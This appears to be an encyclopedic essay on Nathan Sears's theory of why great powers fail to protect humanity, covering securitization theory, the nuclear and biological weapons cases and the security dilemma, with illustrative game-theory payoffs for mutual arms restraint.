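# National security framings and the survival of humanity in great-power rivalry

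## Security, survival and who is to be protected

In the study of international relations, a national security framing describes a danger as a threat to one country, usually from a rival, which that country must meet with its own power. Some scholars argue that such framings help explain why the strongest states have done so little about dangers that could destroy everyone, such as nuclear war. The political scientist Nathan Sears developed this argument most fully in a 2023 dissertation on why great powers fail to protect humanity. The argument builds on an older theory about how issues come to be treated as security matters, and much of the evidence for it comes from the history of nuclear weapons.

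Governments plainly care about survival. World military spending rose for the eleventh year running in 2025, to $2,887 billion, or 2.5 per cent of the world's output, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026). The United States, China and Russia accounted for 51 per cent of it. Haydn Belfield (2023), in the tribute *Nathan Sears*, recalls that Sears once asked which states have the material means to destroy humanity, and named the same three. They spend some of their money guarding against one another. SIPRI reports that the United States put more into nuclear and conventional forces in 2025, partly to deter China.

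By comparison, the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, lacks an institutional structure and formal arrangements for verification, according to CBW Events (2026), a service that reports on the treaty's meetings. The comparison is loose, because a treaty costs less than a fleet and CBW Events also counts it a success that biological weapons did not spread as widely as many people feared. The budgets therefore show that states will pay for survival, but they don't by themselves show that states neglect common dangers. The narrower question is why a government that accepts that some weapon or technology could kill everyone so often asks first what it will do for the country's position against a rival.

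A species-level threat is a danger that could end civilization or kill all or most of humanity. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, calls this an existential threat to humanity, with outcomes ranging from the collapse of civilization to extinction, and discusses only threats that humans create. The word "could" matters because people may identify such a threat before it is capable of that much harm. The few atomic bombs that existed in 1945 could destroy cities, and people who called the bomb a threat to mankind were forecasting what would follow.

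A great power is ordinarily defined as a state strong enough that every other state has to reckon with it. Sears wanted to define it instead by the capacity to destroy the world. The two definitions pick out much the same states today, but not in 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union were clearly great powers though neither could have wiped out humanity. The ordinary definition is therefore the usable one for historical cases.

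Anarchy means that no authority stands above states, not that there is disorder. A state cannot call on police or courts with any confidence to protect it or enforce a rival's promises, so it relies on its own strength and its allies. *Conceptualizing Security*, published by E-International Relations, recounts with reference to Kenneth Waltz's 1979 theory that security scholars long took this condition as given and interpreted states' behaviour in light of it. One consequence is the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions alarm another. Sears argued in *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* that humanity's capacity to destroy itself upsets the old assumptions about security and survival. Relying on itself was once a reasonable way for a state to survive, but it is less obviously so if the combined precautions of all states can kill everyone.

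### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitization means presenting something as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside ordinary politics. Ole Wæver developed the idea in the late 1980s, and he and Barry Buzan became the best-known members of what others call the Copenhagen School. In the spring of 2020, for example, a head of government announces a Covid lockdown on television, warning that a new virus will overwhelm the hospitals and kill a great many people unless everyone stays at home. The head of government is the securitizing actor, and the population is the referent object, the thing said to need protection. The audience is the viewers, who have to comply, and the legislature, which has to pass the emergency law. The extraordinary measures include closing schools and fining people for leaving the house. Influenza also fills hospitals in an ordinary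 winter, but hardly anyone proposes such measures. The difference is due partly to the virus itself and partly to what somebody with authority said about it and other people's willingness to go along.

The theory treats the broadcast as an act. E-International Relations quotes the 1998 book by Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde: "By saying the words, something is done." The book compares such speech to betting, promising and naming a ship. A securitizing speech creates a permission if the audience accepts it, much as a promise creates an obligation. The danger may still be real. Juha Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) grants that many things can threaten what people value, but a threat has no official status until someone does the political work of giving it one.

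The theory is weakest in its account of audience acceptance. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, gives the example of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair did not win over the public, but he won the vote in Parliament, which was enough. So there may be several audiences, and a leader may want moral support from one but need formal consent from another. It is also hard to tell when an audience has accepted anything. The review mentions a proposal to infer acceptance from a change in policy, but objects that policy can change by degrees.

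That proposal has a worse defect when applied to great powers and humanity. Suppose a historian's only evidence that leaders had accepted a national framing of a weapon is that they went on to build it. The historian cannot then use the framing to explain why they built it. An explanation needs a record of what leaders said and wrote, preferably in private, before they decided.

Vuori follows Wæver in holding that successful securitization is neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with a threat. Governments can take security measures without talking about survival, and an audience can agree that survival is at stake while the danger continues as before. The theory is therefore compatible with the argument that states fail to protect humanity because they describe the danger wrongly, but does not entail it.

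Macrosecuritization is securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, such as a civilization or humanity. The early theory concentrated on states and similar groups because they easily come to see one another as threats, whereas a speaker who appeals to the whole world has trouble finding an audience. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) addressed the gap between these two levels by proposing that some securitizations work on a larger scale and tie many national ones together. Their candidates were the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror, which differ in kind. The Cold War set one ideology's hopes for mankind against another's, and in practice each side's cause was closely tied to the power of its leading state. A macrosecuritization comes close to the humanity securitization that the rest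 of the argument requires only when the claim is that something physically threatens humanity or the planet, as with nuclear war. A humanity securitization frames the danger as a threat to all people and calls for joint restraint.

### The atomic bomb described in two ways

National and humanity securitization both involve claiming that someone's survival is at stake and that ordinary politics is inadequate to the threat. They differ in whether the survival at stake is the nation's or humanity's.

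| | National securitization | Humanity securitization |
|---|---|---|
| Referent object | One state, sometimes with its allies | All people |
| Source of the threat | A rival, and what the rival may do with the weapon or technology | The weapon or technology itself, whoever holds it |
| Audience | Officials, legislators and voters at home | Other great powers as well |
| Measures that follow | Armament, secrecy, deterrence, a lead over the rival | Joint restraint, inspection, limits on sovereignty |

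In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that its members had come to make "a choice between the quick and the dead". *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security* (Rhys Lewis-Jones, 2025) opens with these words. The quick are the living, and Baruch meant the living of every country. On this view the bomb is dangerous in anybody's hands, and the remedy is international control of atomic energy. Some people went further and called for a world government.

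The other description starts from the same physics. The bomb could destroy an American city or a Soviet one, so what mattered was who had it. Washington feared a Soviet bomb, so it made sense to guard the secret and stay ahead. The American bomb already existed, so it made sense for Moscow to build its own quickly. Neither government had to be wrong about what the weapon could do. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a study of how the bomb came to stay, covers this period. Its author's summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, describes Harry Truman as only half persuaded of the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

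The national security framing has an advantage over the framing of humanity's survival. As Vuori points out, states have written national emergencies into their laws, so declaring one gives officials new powers. An international declaration of a climate emergency mostly records that a serious threat exists, and gives no one comparable powers. The national framing would keep its advantage even if every government were sincere, because a leader who securitizes an issue on behalf of the nation addresses an audience that can grant what the leader asks for, while one who does so on behalf of humanity needs the consent of foreign governments, some of them hostile.

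The sincerity of appeals to humanity is also in doubt, because particular actors make them. Vuori remarks that global security speech is often presented as if it had no particular author and no national interest behind it. Baruch spoke for the only government that had atomic bombs, and a Soviet listener could reasonably wonder whose advantage the plan would protect. Hobson and Corry (2023), in an essay also called *Existential security*, turn this into a general objection to Sears. They argue that any claim to speak for humanity is made from some position within an unequal world, and may serve a dominant set of interests "posing as humanity". They also doubt that the logic of security can simply be moved from the state to the species, since it developed around sovereignty and a division between us and them. Sears used Wæver's theory to recommend security talk on a larger scale, although Wæver,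 its founder, was wary of such talk and wanted less security and more politics.

I don't think the objection invalidates the contrast in the table, though it does make the right-hand column harder to observe. When a statesman invokes mankind, the words fit a humanity framing, but a historian still has to check whether the policy behind them called for restraint from the statesman's own side. Conversely, Lewis-Jones notes that the two outlooks are often intertwined, since a nuclear war that ended civilization would also defeat the aims of national security.

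### Three versions of the claim

Sears argued that great powers that fear and distrust one another treat dangers to the whole species as matters of national advantage or weakness. As a result, they often put great effort into building weapons and guarding secrets but fail to reduce the common danger. Sears thought that applying the national security frame could even make that danger worse.

The sentence runs together several causal claims that can be true or false separately.

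*Rivalry causes the national framing.* If this claim is right, we would expect governments to describe the same danger differently as their relations with a rival improve or worsen, and states with no serious rival to find it easier to speak of humanity. The claim could be true whether or not the framing affects what states do.

The national framing may itself cause inaction. Once leaders have told their public that the country's existence depends on keeping ahead of an enemy, a concession may look like surrender; Wæver likened securitization to raising a bet. The framing may also lead governments to consult people whose job is to prevail over the rival. If the framing does cause inaction, persuading leaders to see the danger differently could change the outcome even while the rivalry continued.

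*Rivalry causes inaction directly, and the framing only accompanies it.* Two hostile governments may each be fully convinced that a weapon threatens mankind and still refuse to give it up, because neither can be sure that the other will. National security is then the reason they give in public, and they would still refuse if they stopped talking about it. The political scientist Florian Rabitz explains weak cooperation over new technologies in a somewhat similar way. On this account, uncertainty about the technology and the distribution of material capacities among states create a severe collective action problem, in which all would gain from cooperating but each has reason to hold back. The explanation does not depend on how anyone describes the technology.

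The full argument requires both of the first two versions, with rivalry leading to the framing and the framing leading to inaction. The third version is the hardest alternative to rule out because it makes nearly the same predictions, including bitter rivalry, nationalistic language and no agreement. A case with those features therefore cannot decide between them. The informative cases are those in which the framing changed while the rivalry stayed roughly constant, though researchers still have to check that leaders did not change their language because an agreement was already in sight. Sears's dissertation at least offers variation in outcomes, since it compares dangers on which the great powers agreed to act with others on which they did not.

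Both accounts might also overlook that states can neglect a danger for reasons that have little to do with rivals. The summary of the 2026 article argues that people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity when it was invented, and that by the time most of them recognized that it did, institutions had grown up around it that were hard to undo. The low yearly probability of nuclear war then made the problem easy to put off. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought such a war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. In 1986, Howard Schuman and his colleagues suggested that this was because people regarded nuclear war as a worry for the distant future and felt they could do nothing about it.

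## Sears's theory of why great powers fail to protect humanity

Nathan Sears finished his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, at the University of Toronto in early 2023. He was looking to turn it into a book when he died in a fire in Montreal that March, aged 35. In the abstract, which appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears asks why states do not find the will and resources to remove dangers that could end civilization. He answers that great powers think about such dangers through two conflicting narratives, one about humanity and the other about the nation. They may agree to act if the narrative about humanity prevails, but they compete if the national one does. The dissertation is best read as an answer to a question his earlier papers left open.

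### How Sears came to the question

In his 2020 article on existential security, Sears proposed a policy framework as an alternative to national security and human security, which aims to protect individuals as well as states. His framework took humankind as the referent object, planned across generations, and gave responsibility to both states and global institutions. Its means included resilience and mutual restraint. No state can practise mutual restraint alone, so the proposal depended on rivals cooperating. Hobson and Corry read Sears as largely positive about whether such security was attainable and desirable. But Belfield, in *Nathan Sears*, quotes reflections from September 2020 in which Sears called his own work "guilty of papering-over difference" for the sake of creating a single humanity.

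In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, Sears supported the proposal with the theory that the destructive forces available in a given period determine which ways of organizing protection can work. The theory implies that states that still rely on self-help endanger themselves, but it doesn't explain why they continue to do so.

In a 2021 paper, Sears narrowed down which states' behaviour needed explaining. He assessed whether the capabilities of eight leading states (China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) each amounted to a threat to humanity through nuclear war, climate change or artificial intelligence. Only China, Russia and the United States met his standard. France, India and the United Kingdom also have nuclear weapons, so possessing them was evidently not enough. Sears also discussed the implications for states'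 responsibility, which he thought varied with their power, and for the possibility that the great powers might manage these threats together.

Sears also wrote a more speculative paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that intelligent life seems likely to exist elsewhere in the universe although nobody has found evidence of it. He suggested that civilizations learn how to destroy themselves before they build the political structures that would stop them. On Earth, states have agreed to act on some dangers and not on others, though they lived under anarchy the whole time. His suggestion alone would lead us to expect almost uniform failure, so some factor that varies must explain the difference. In his dissertation, he tries to identify that factor.

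### From a warning to a failure

In Sears's definition, macrosecuritization failure occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard describes a danger as a threat to humanity's existence and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but the warning does not bring about "a response by states that is sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin 2024), which applies the theory to artificial intelligence, quotes this definition.

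Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure excludes cases where states ignore a terrible danger that nobody credible has warned them about. It also sets a higher bar for success than Wæver's original theory, in which a securitization succeeds when its audience accepts it, whereas Sears considers whether states did enough about the danger. The definition therefore groups a government that never believed the warning with one that believed it but could not get a rival to sign an agreement, even though a remedy for one failure might do nothing for the other.

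Warnings about threats to humanity usually come from people who cannot act on them. The chemists who said in the 1970s that gases from refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer had no power to ban the gases. When the danger is to a single country, the person who raises the alarm may be a president with an army and a budget. Sears points out that no world body has the authority and capabilities to speak for humanity and provide its security. The matter therefore falls to the great powers. According to Deogin, they are both the main speakers and the main audience, so a government that accepts the warning still has to convince its rivals.

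The national and humanity framings then compete as narratives within each great power. Scientists may tell a cabinet that a new weapon endangers everyone and that nobody should have it, while the general staff tells the same cabinet that the enemy is about to get it. Both may be correct, and the cabinet has to decide which to act on.

Sears is more definite about the effects of national securitization than about those of humanity securitization. He argues that where national securitization prevails, rivalry leads the great powers to put their own power and security ahead of the survival of humankind, because they fear "the Other" more than they fear the common danger. He says only that humanity securitization "can open space" for agreement among them if it prevails.

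The need for consensus makes failure likely. Suppose that three great powers have to agree, and that the humanity narrative has an even and independent chance of winning in each. All three will adopt it one time in eight. With two great powers, the figure is one in four. Real governments watch one another, so their choices aren't independent, and imitation could make agreement more common than this. Still, the need for unanimity could by itself roughly account for a record with more failures than successes, so Sears has to explain which warnings fail.

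It is also unclear where rivalry belongs in the sequence. Sears treats it as the central dynamic behind failure, and in his account it causes harm after the national narrative has prevailed. But hostile governments fear one another before anyone issues a warning, and that fear is surely part of why the national narrative prevails. Rivalry and the narrative may well reinforce each other, as each side's weapons confirm what the other already suspected. A historian who finds rivalry in the records could therefore read it as either a cause or an effect of the narrative.

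### What decides which narrative wins

Sears names three conditions that favour one narrative or the other. He states each in one line of the abstract, so readers have to work out what each predicts.

When the distribution of power is stable, none of the strongest states expects to lose its rank through a single agreement, so officials can more easily treat a weapon as everybody's problem. When one state is rising or another is losing its lead, the same agreement might lock a state into an inferior position or give away an advantage it won't have again, so the national narrative should do better. The atomic bomb unsettled the distribution of power in 1945, and another invention of that importance could do the same. Governments would therefore tend to receive warnings about such inventions when they are least inclined to listen.

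The lock-in described in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* is a reason to doubt that the same warning would succeed later, once both sides had the weapon and neither expected to gain much from more of it. If this argument and Sears's are both right, there is no very good time for a warning, because by the time the balance of power is favourable, institutions are already locked in.

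The power and interests of the securitizing actors inside a country also matter. We should expect a national narrative where the armed forces want a weapon and the head of government listens to them. The humanity narrative has a better chance where scientists have standing and no strong ministry wants the weapon. Deogin illustrates the roles of access and money. The atomic scientists mostly began to campaign for restraint after the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, when they had lost much of their influence. Opponents of climate action heavily outspent climate scientists in the early years.

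Some independent evidence supports the idea that the speaker's institution shapes the narrative. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. Government departments described AI in ways that reflected their mandates, while technical organizations tended to present it as a danger to humanity as a whole. The study covers one country and one technology, and it did not measure whether what these organizations said persuaded officials.

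Finally, Sears includes political leaders' beliefs and perceptions about threats. Leaders must judge both how much harm the weapon could do and how far to trust the rival, and these judgments can support opposite policies. A leader who is certain that a weapon could end civilization may conclude that nobody should have it, or that above all the enemy must not have it first. So the prediction has to be that a humanity narrative wins when leaders on every side fear the weapon more than they fear each other, not merely when they are alarmed by it. In 1946, for example, even if Truman had been fully convinced, he would still have needed Stalin to agree.

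Two of these three conditions lie inside states, which makes the theory broader than an account based purely on the security dilemma. In a pure account, any two great powers equally unable to verify each other's intentions would arm against each other, regardless of who governs or which ministry has the most influence. Sears allows that the same two states, with the same weapons, might behave differently after a change of leader or after a group of scientists gained a hearing. His theory can therefore explain an agreement between states that remain rivals, which the security dilemma alone explains poorly.

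Arguments of this type are often criticized for neglecting incentives. Replying to Deogin's essay, Stephen Clare objected that it presented the choice between national and humanity securitization as a choice of narratives, when states might race because falling behind is dangerous, whatever story they tell. The objection has some force against anyone who treats the narrative as freely chosen. It applies less to Sears, because one of his conditions is the distribution of power and another includes the interests of domestic groups. But this means that incentives may explain much of the failure to protect humanity, with narratives as the form in which leaders discuss them.

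The theory's breadth is also a weakness. If each of the three conditions can only favour one narrative or the other, there are eight possible combinations. The theory makes clear predictions only for the two in which all three conditions favour the same narrative. For the other six, it needs a rule about which condition counts most. Sears's summary, that macrosecuritization fails "when these conditions favour" national securitization, gives no such rule. If power is stable and the scientists are heard, but one leader is deeply suspicious, either success or failure would be easy to explain afterwards.

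### The ten episodes

Sears surveyed ten attempts to present something as a threat to humanity. Deogin lists them all and describes four as successes or partial successes. Belfield, summarizing the thesis in *Nathan Sears*, sorts them the same way but leaves out the ozone hole and treats climate change as one item.

| Episode | What the warning was about | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Atomic weapons in the hands of separate states | Failure |
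| Nuclear proliferation | More states acquiring nuclear weapons | Success or partial success |
| Biological weapons | Disease used as a weapon | Success or partial success |
| Ozone hole | Loss of the layer that screens out ultraviolet light | Success or partial success |
| Nuclear winter | Smoke from burning cities blocking sunlight and ruining harvests | Success or partial success |
| Global warming | Rising temperatures caused by greenhouse gases | Failure |
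| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Any state's possession of nuclear weapons | Failure |
| Artificial intelligence | Systems that people might be unable to control | Failure |
| Climate emergency | Renewed warnings that warming had become urgent | Failure |
| Biodiversity loss | The disappearance of species and ecosystems | Failure |

These amount to fewer than ten independent tests, because four concern nuclear weapons, two concern the climate, and what governments decided in one must have affected the next. In the nuclear episodes, the great powers could agree to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but did not agree to a prohibition that would have applied to their own. Self-interest would explain this pattern without a theory of narratives.

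Other scholars dispute how Sears classifies some cases. Belfield questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, given that the Soviet Union later cheated on an enormous scale. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has yet succeeded. They look for the reason in how policymakers think about time.

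Climate change and biodiversity loss raise a difficulty for the theory. In Deogin's summary, national securitization beat humanity securitization in every significant failure. But it is hard to say which rival governments had in mind when they neglected species loss. By Deogin's account, the well-funded opponents of climate action wanted to stop climate change being treated as a security issue at all. They were not offering a competing story about national survival. A warning can therefore fail because officials conclude that nobody's survival is at stake. Sears's condition about domestic actors can explain such failures, since it covers powerful groups with an interest in inaction, but the contest between two security narratives can't.

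Sears chose three of the ten for detailed study: the international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and artificial intelligence from 2014 to the time of writing. The United States and the Soviet Union were the leading powers in the first two cases. They were still adversaries in 1972, yet they agreed on biological weapons after failing to agree on atomic energy. Rivalry alone can't explain the difference, but the stability of power might. The American atomic monopoly of 1946 was bound to be temporary, whereas by 1972 both countries had large nuclear arsenals and neither depended on biological weapons to deter the other. That lack of dependence also weakens the comparison, because the type of weapon may explain the different outcomes.

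### What would count against the theory

The most damaging discovery for Sears's theory would be that the great powers had accepted real limits on a weapon capable of killing everyone, while the private papers in each capital contained only arguments about national advantage. The theory rules this out, because national securitization would have prevailed everywhere and humanity would still be safer. Such an agreement is plausible. Lewis-Jones points out that a nuclear war that ended civilization would defeat national security too, so even a government that cared only about its own country would have a reason to accept limits.

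A defender of Sears could reply that a bargain of this kind isn't a macrosecuritization, because nobody had persuaded the great powers of a threat to humanity. The reply is consistent with the definitions, but Sears set out to explain why states fail to protect humankind. If they can protect it without the humanity narrative, his theory explains only how they respond to that narrative.

Leaders on every side might sincerely fear a weapon and still fail to agree. One such case would not refute Sears, because he claims only that the humanity narrative allows for consensus. Several would favour the simpler view that rivalry prevents agreement directly.

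Sears's theory would be contradicted if great powers reached an agreement while power was shifting, their armed forces wanted the weapon and their leaders distrusted each other. For the test to be fair, researchers would have to judge whether those conditions held before they knew the result. They can no longer do this for atomic energy and germ weapons, because everyone knows how the negotiations ended. They could do it for artificial intelligence, since events were still under way when Sears was writing. The theory would fail that test if Washington and Beijing accepted binding limits on artificial intelligence while each still regarded the other as the main threat.

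## How distrust turns a shared danger into a rival's threat

Sears's theory centres on fear between great powers. The security dilemma is the usual explanation for why two states can come to fear each other even when neither wants a war. John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described groups living side by side with no authority above them. Each worries that the others may attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to be safe. The others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which starts what Herz called a "vicious circle". Herz regarded the world of the atomic bomb as an extreme case of a problem as old as human society.

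The historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea by studying past wars. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, Butterfield (1950) wrote that people see only the enemy's sins during a war, but that long afterwards a historian often finds two sides that were each half right, caught in a predicament that set them at cross-purposes. Booth and Wheeler (2008) write in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* that Butterfield thought the root of the trouble was that neither side could enter into the other's fear. A government knows it built its weapons for defence and finds it hard to believe that anyone sincerely thinks otherwise.

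The circle starts with uncertainty about what the other side intends. Its weapons don't resolve that uncertainty, because most can be used for either attack or defence. Booth and Wheeler give the example of American missile defences, which Washington presented as a shield against Iran and North Korea. Critics abroad pointed out that a country with a shield can strike first and then block whatever the victim has left to fire back. Even knowing the other leaders' intentions would not be enough, because, as Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors to it. A cautious government therefore arms, and its rival, which has the same doubts, arms in reply.

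The rival's reply then seems to confirm the original suspicion. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally asked Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, about the treaty that created NATO. Acheson said that it was aimed only at aggressors, and that any nation that felt threatened should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. Jervis uses the exchange to illustrate the mistake. If Americans assume that Moscow knows they are peaceful, they will take any Soviet objection as proof that the Soviets are not peaceful.

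An example with invented numbers shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose an American official thinks it 80 per cent likely that the Soviet government wants only security, then learns it has begun a new weapons programme. Suppose also that an aggressive government would certainly begin one, and that a peaceful but frightened government would do so half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Moscow is peaceful falls to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1), or two thirds. An official who shares Acheson's view thinks a peaceful government would have no reason to arm, so the 0.5 becomes zero and the official concludes that Moscow is certainly aggressive.

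This explains why rivals arm, but not why they would lose sight of a danger to everyone. That depends on what leaders fear about a weapon. Jervis argued that the strongest force behind the security dilemma is the fear of being exploited, which here means holding back while the rival goes ahead. One of his examples is the American debate over whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the super. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

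The catastrophe in that sentence is a Soviet lead. The supporters did not need to deny that the weapon was terrible, because that was why they feared Stalin having it first. Once officials reason this way, a warning about the weapon becomes an argument for building it, and a scientist who convinces them that it is ten times as destructive as they had thought may only make them build it faster.

Fear of a rival can also keep a country from considering joint restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways in Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The army compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did. It concluded that Britain should build, because Britain would be much worse off if Russia built alone, whereas if both built, Britain would have wasted money but be no worse off. It never considered that neither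 might build. The railway threatened nobody's existence, but if two rivals were deciding whether to build a weapon that could kill everyone, they would remove the danger only by both choosing not to build it.

### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to build a new weapon without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, and B's values mirror A's. The numbers are illustrative.

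| | No shared danger | Shared danger | Shared danger, and falling behind is disastrous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A arms alone | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Both arm | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A restrains and B arms | 0 | −1 | −11 |
| Trust that A needs | more than 2/3 | more than 1/3 | more than 11/13 |

The first column has the same order of preferences as the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau that Jervis uses to introduce the problem. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well. If one chases a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter likes stag best, but one who expects another to chase a rabbit should do the same.

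Let *p* be A's trust in B, meaning the probability A assigns to B's restraint. If A shows restraint, its expected payoff is 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*. If A arms, its expected payoff is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is better for A when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3.

The second column gives the payoffs if the weapon endangers everyone, whoever builds it, so that each country loses 1 if one of them arms and 2 if both do. Restraint is now worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1, and arming is worth 2*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 2*p*. A does better by restraining when 5*p* − 1 > 2*p*, which means *p* > 1/3. A can therefore hold back even if it thinks B will probably arm. Advocates of humanity securitization hope for this effect when they try to convince governments that a weapon threatens all of them.

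In the third column the shared danger stays the same, but A now believes that being left behind would be a disaster, worth −10 before the shared cost and −11 after it. Restraint is worth 4*p* − 11(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 11 and arming is still worth 2*p*, so restraint is the better choice only if *p* exceeds 11/13, or about 85 per cent. If each country thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to show restraint, both will arm, although both would still prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. Each will then trust the other less because it has seen the other arm.

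A still believes the warning, and the shared danger still counts in favour of restraint. Without it, the threshold in the third case would be 12/13, or about 92 per cent. But the danger lowers the threshold by only about 8 percentage points, compared with 33 when falling behind was merely unpleasant. The harm from the shared danger would have to be nearly eight times as large to bring the threshold back to one third. A would restrain whatever it expected of B only if that harm were more than twelve times as large. At that point A would rather fall behind, with everything it fears from that, than add to the danger by joining the race.

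Even that result depends on the second country's weapons adding to the danger. Sometimes one programme may be enough to create the full danger, as with an engineered germ that would spread everywhere if it escaped. If A is sure that B will go ahead with such a programme, A can't prevent the danger by holding back, so it will arm however much it dreads the outcome.

The example leaves out a lot. Real governments move more than once, and they may also resent a rival's gains for their own sake, which makes agreement even harder. More importantly, the −10 is the leaders' own judgement. Jervis stresses that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from the actual situation. The Soviet Union survived four years in which the United States had the bomb and it did not. So historians have to look for evidence of the −10, as they do for the framing itself, in what leaders said before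 they decided to arm.

The example is also consistent with the national security framing either causing inaction or only accompanying it. A president's speeches about survival may lower the value of falling behind from 0 towards −10, or a cabinet may reach −10 just by studying the military position.

### Mild dilemmas and real conflicts

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence and whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and the weapons are indistinguishable. Europe before 1914 came close to this, at least in the minds of its generals. The dilemma is mildest when defence has the advantage and the weapons are distinguishable, because a state can then make itself safe without frightening its neighbours, and any state that buys offensive weapons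 gives warning. Inspections can also help where monitoring is feasible, as can dividing a large bargain into small steps so that neither side loses much if the other cheats.

Jervis's nuclear example is the missile submarine. In 1978 its missiles were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were little use for finding and sinking other submarines. If both superpowers relied on missile submarines, one could build more without weakening the other's ability to retaliate, so the other would not have to respond. Jervis acknowledges that governments might still care who had more, for prestige or bargaining. But even if the arrangement worked perfectly and the arms race slowed, the submarines could still burn every large city in both countries. A mild security dilemma can therefore leave humanity in as much danger as before, and distrust alone cannot explain why states keep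 such weapons.

The other objection is that the fear is sometimes correct. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes greedy states, which the standard advice is to deter, from insecure ones, for which the answer is less simple. In the example, a greedy state is one that values arming alone at 5 instead of 3. Without a shared danger, it would restrain only if 4*p* > 2 + 3*p*. That requires *p* to be greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability, so no amount of trust is enough. But if the shared danger lowers the value of the outcome for each country by 2 when one arms and by 4 when both do, the same greedy state does better by restraining as long as there is any chance that its rival will too. Hostile aims therefore make agreement harder, but a hostile government may still agree if it fears the weapon enough.

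*Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) concludes that the Cold War was at root mostly a clash of social systems rather than a security dilemma. Stalin took opportunities to expand in Iran, Turkey and Korea, and needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home. His successors thought lasting peace was more likely than he had, especially as their nuclear arsenal grew, but they believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along. A guarantee of the existing order would therefore not have satisfied them. American leaders would gladly have kept that order as it was, but they thought this impossible and tried to reduce Soviet power instead, which looked much like aggression to Moscow. Jervis calls such a situation a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides might settle for safety but no available arrangement can provide it.

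Jervis grants that Washington could have done more to calm Soviet fears of the American nuclear monopoly, but finds it hard to imagine any reasonable effort that would have persuaded Stalin to do without nuclear weapons. If Jervis is right, the two governments' failure to show restraint in the 1940s did not stem from a misunderstanding that better communication could have fixed.

The later arms race fits the original theory better. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union could retaliate even after an American first strike. Neither government then had much use for extra weapons except as insurance against the other's. In Jervis's reading, "nightmares of inferiority" now drove both governments far more than any hope of gain, and more empathy on both sides could have brought them closer to a common interest.

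Jervis also describes moments when fear of the weapon outweighed fear of the rival. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, which in retrospect he probably did not have to do, and Khrushchev could probably have held out for more than he got. Neither risked holding out, because the consequences of failing to agree were too grave. Fear of a rival may displace fear of the common danger more easily when officials are deciding what to build, with any war years away, than when war might start within days.

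### Gorbachev and the rebuilding of trust

Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming what he called "Hobbesian fear", the mutual suspicion of people with no authority over them. Herz disagreed, as Wheeler (2008) recounts in *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, and the dispute has continued. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who ran laboratory experiments on the security dilemma, describe two camps. One holds that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even peaceful ones end up competing. The other replies that a peaceful state should always be able to find a gesture that gives up enough to convince others without being too risky to make.

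The experiments tested a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who gave the more hopeful view its standard form. In this model, a trustworthy state would return cooperation and an untrustworthy one would exploit it, but neither state knows which kind the other is. Promises carry little information, because an untrustworthy state can make them just as easily. A concession is more informative if it carries a risk that an untrustworthy state would be less willing to take. Kydd found that trustworthy states can reassure each other when they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The concession must be large enough to distinguish them from untrustworthy states, but if it is too large, even a trustworthy state may not dare to offer it.

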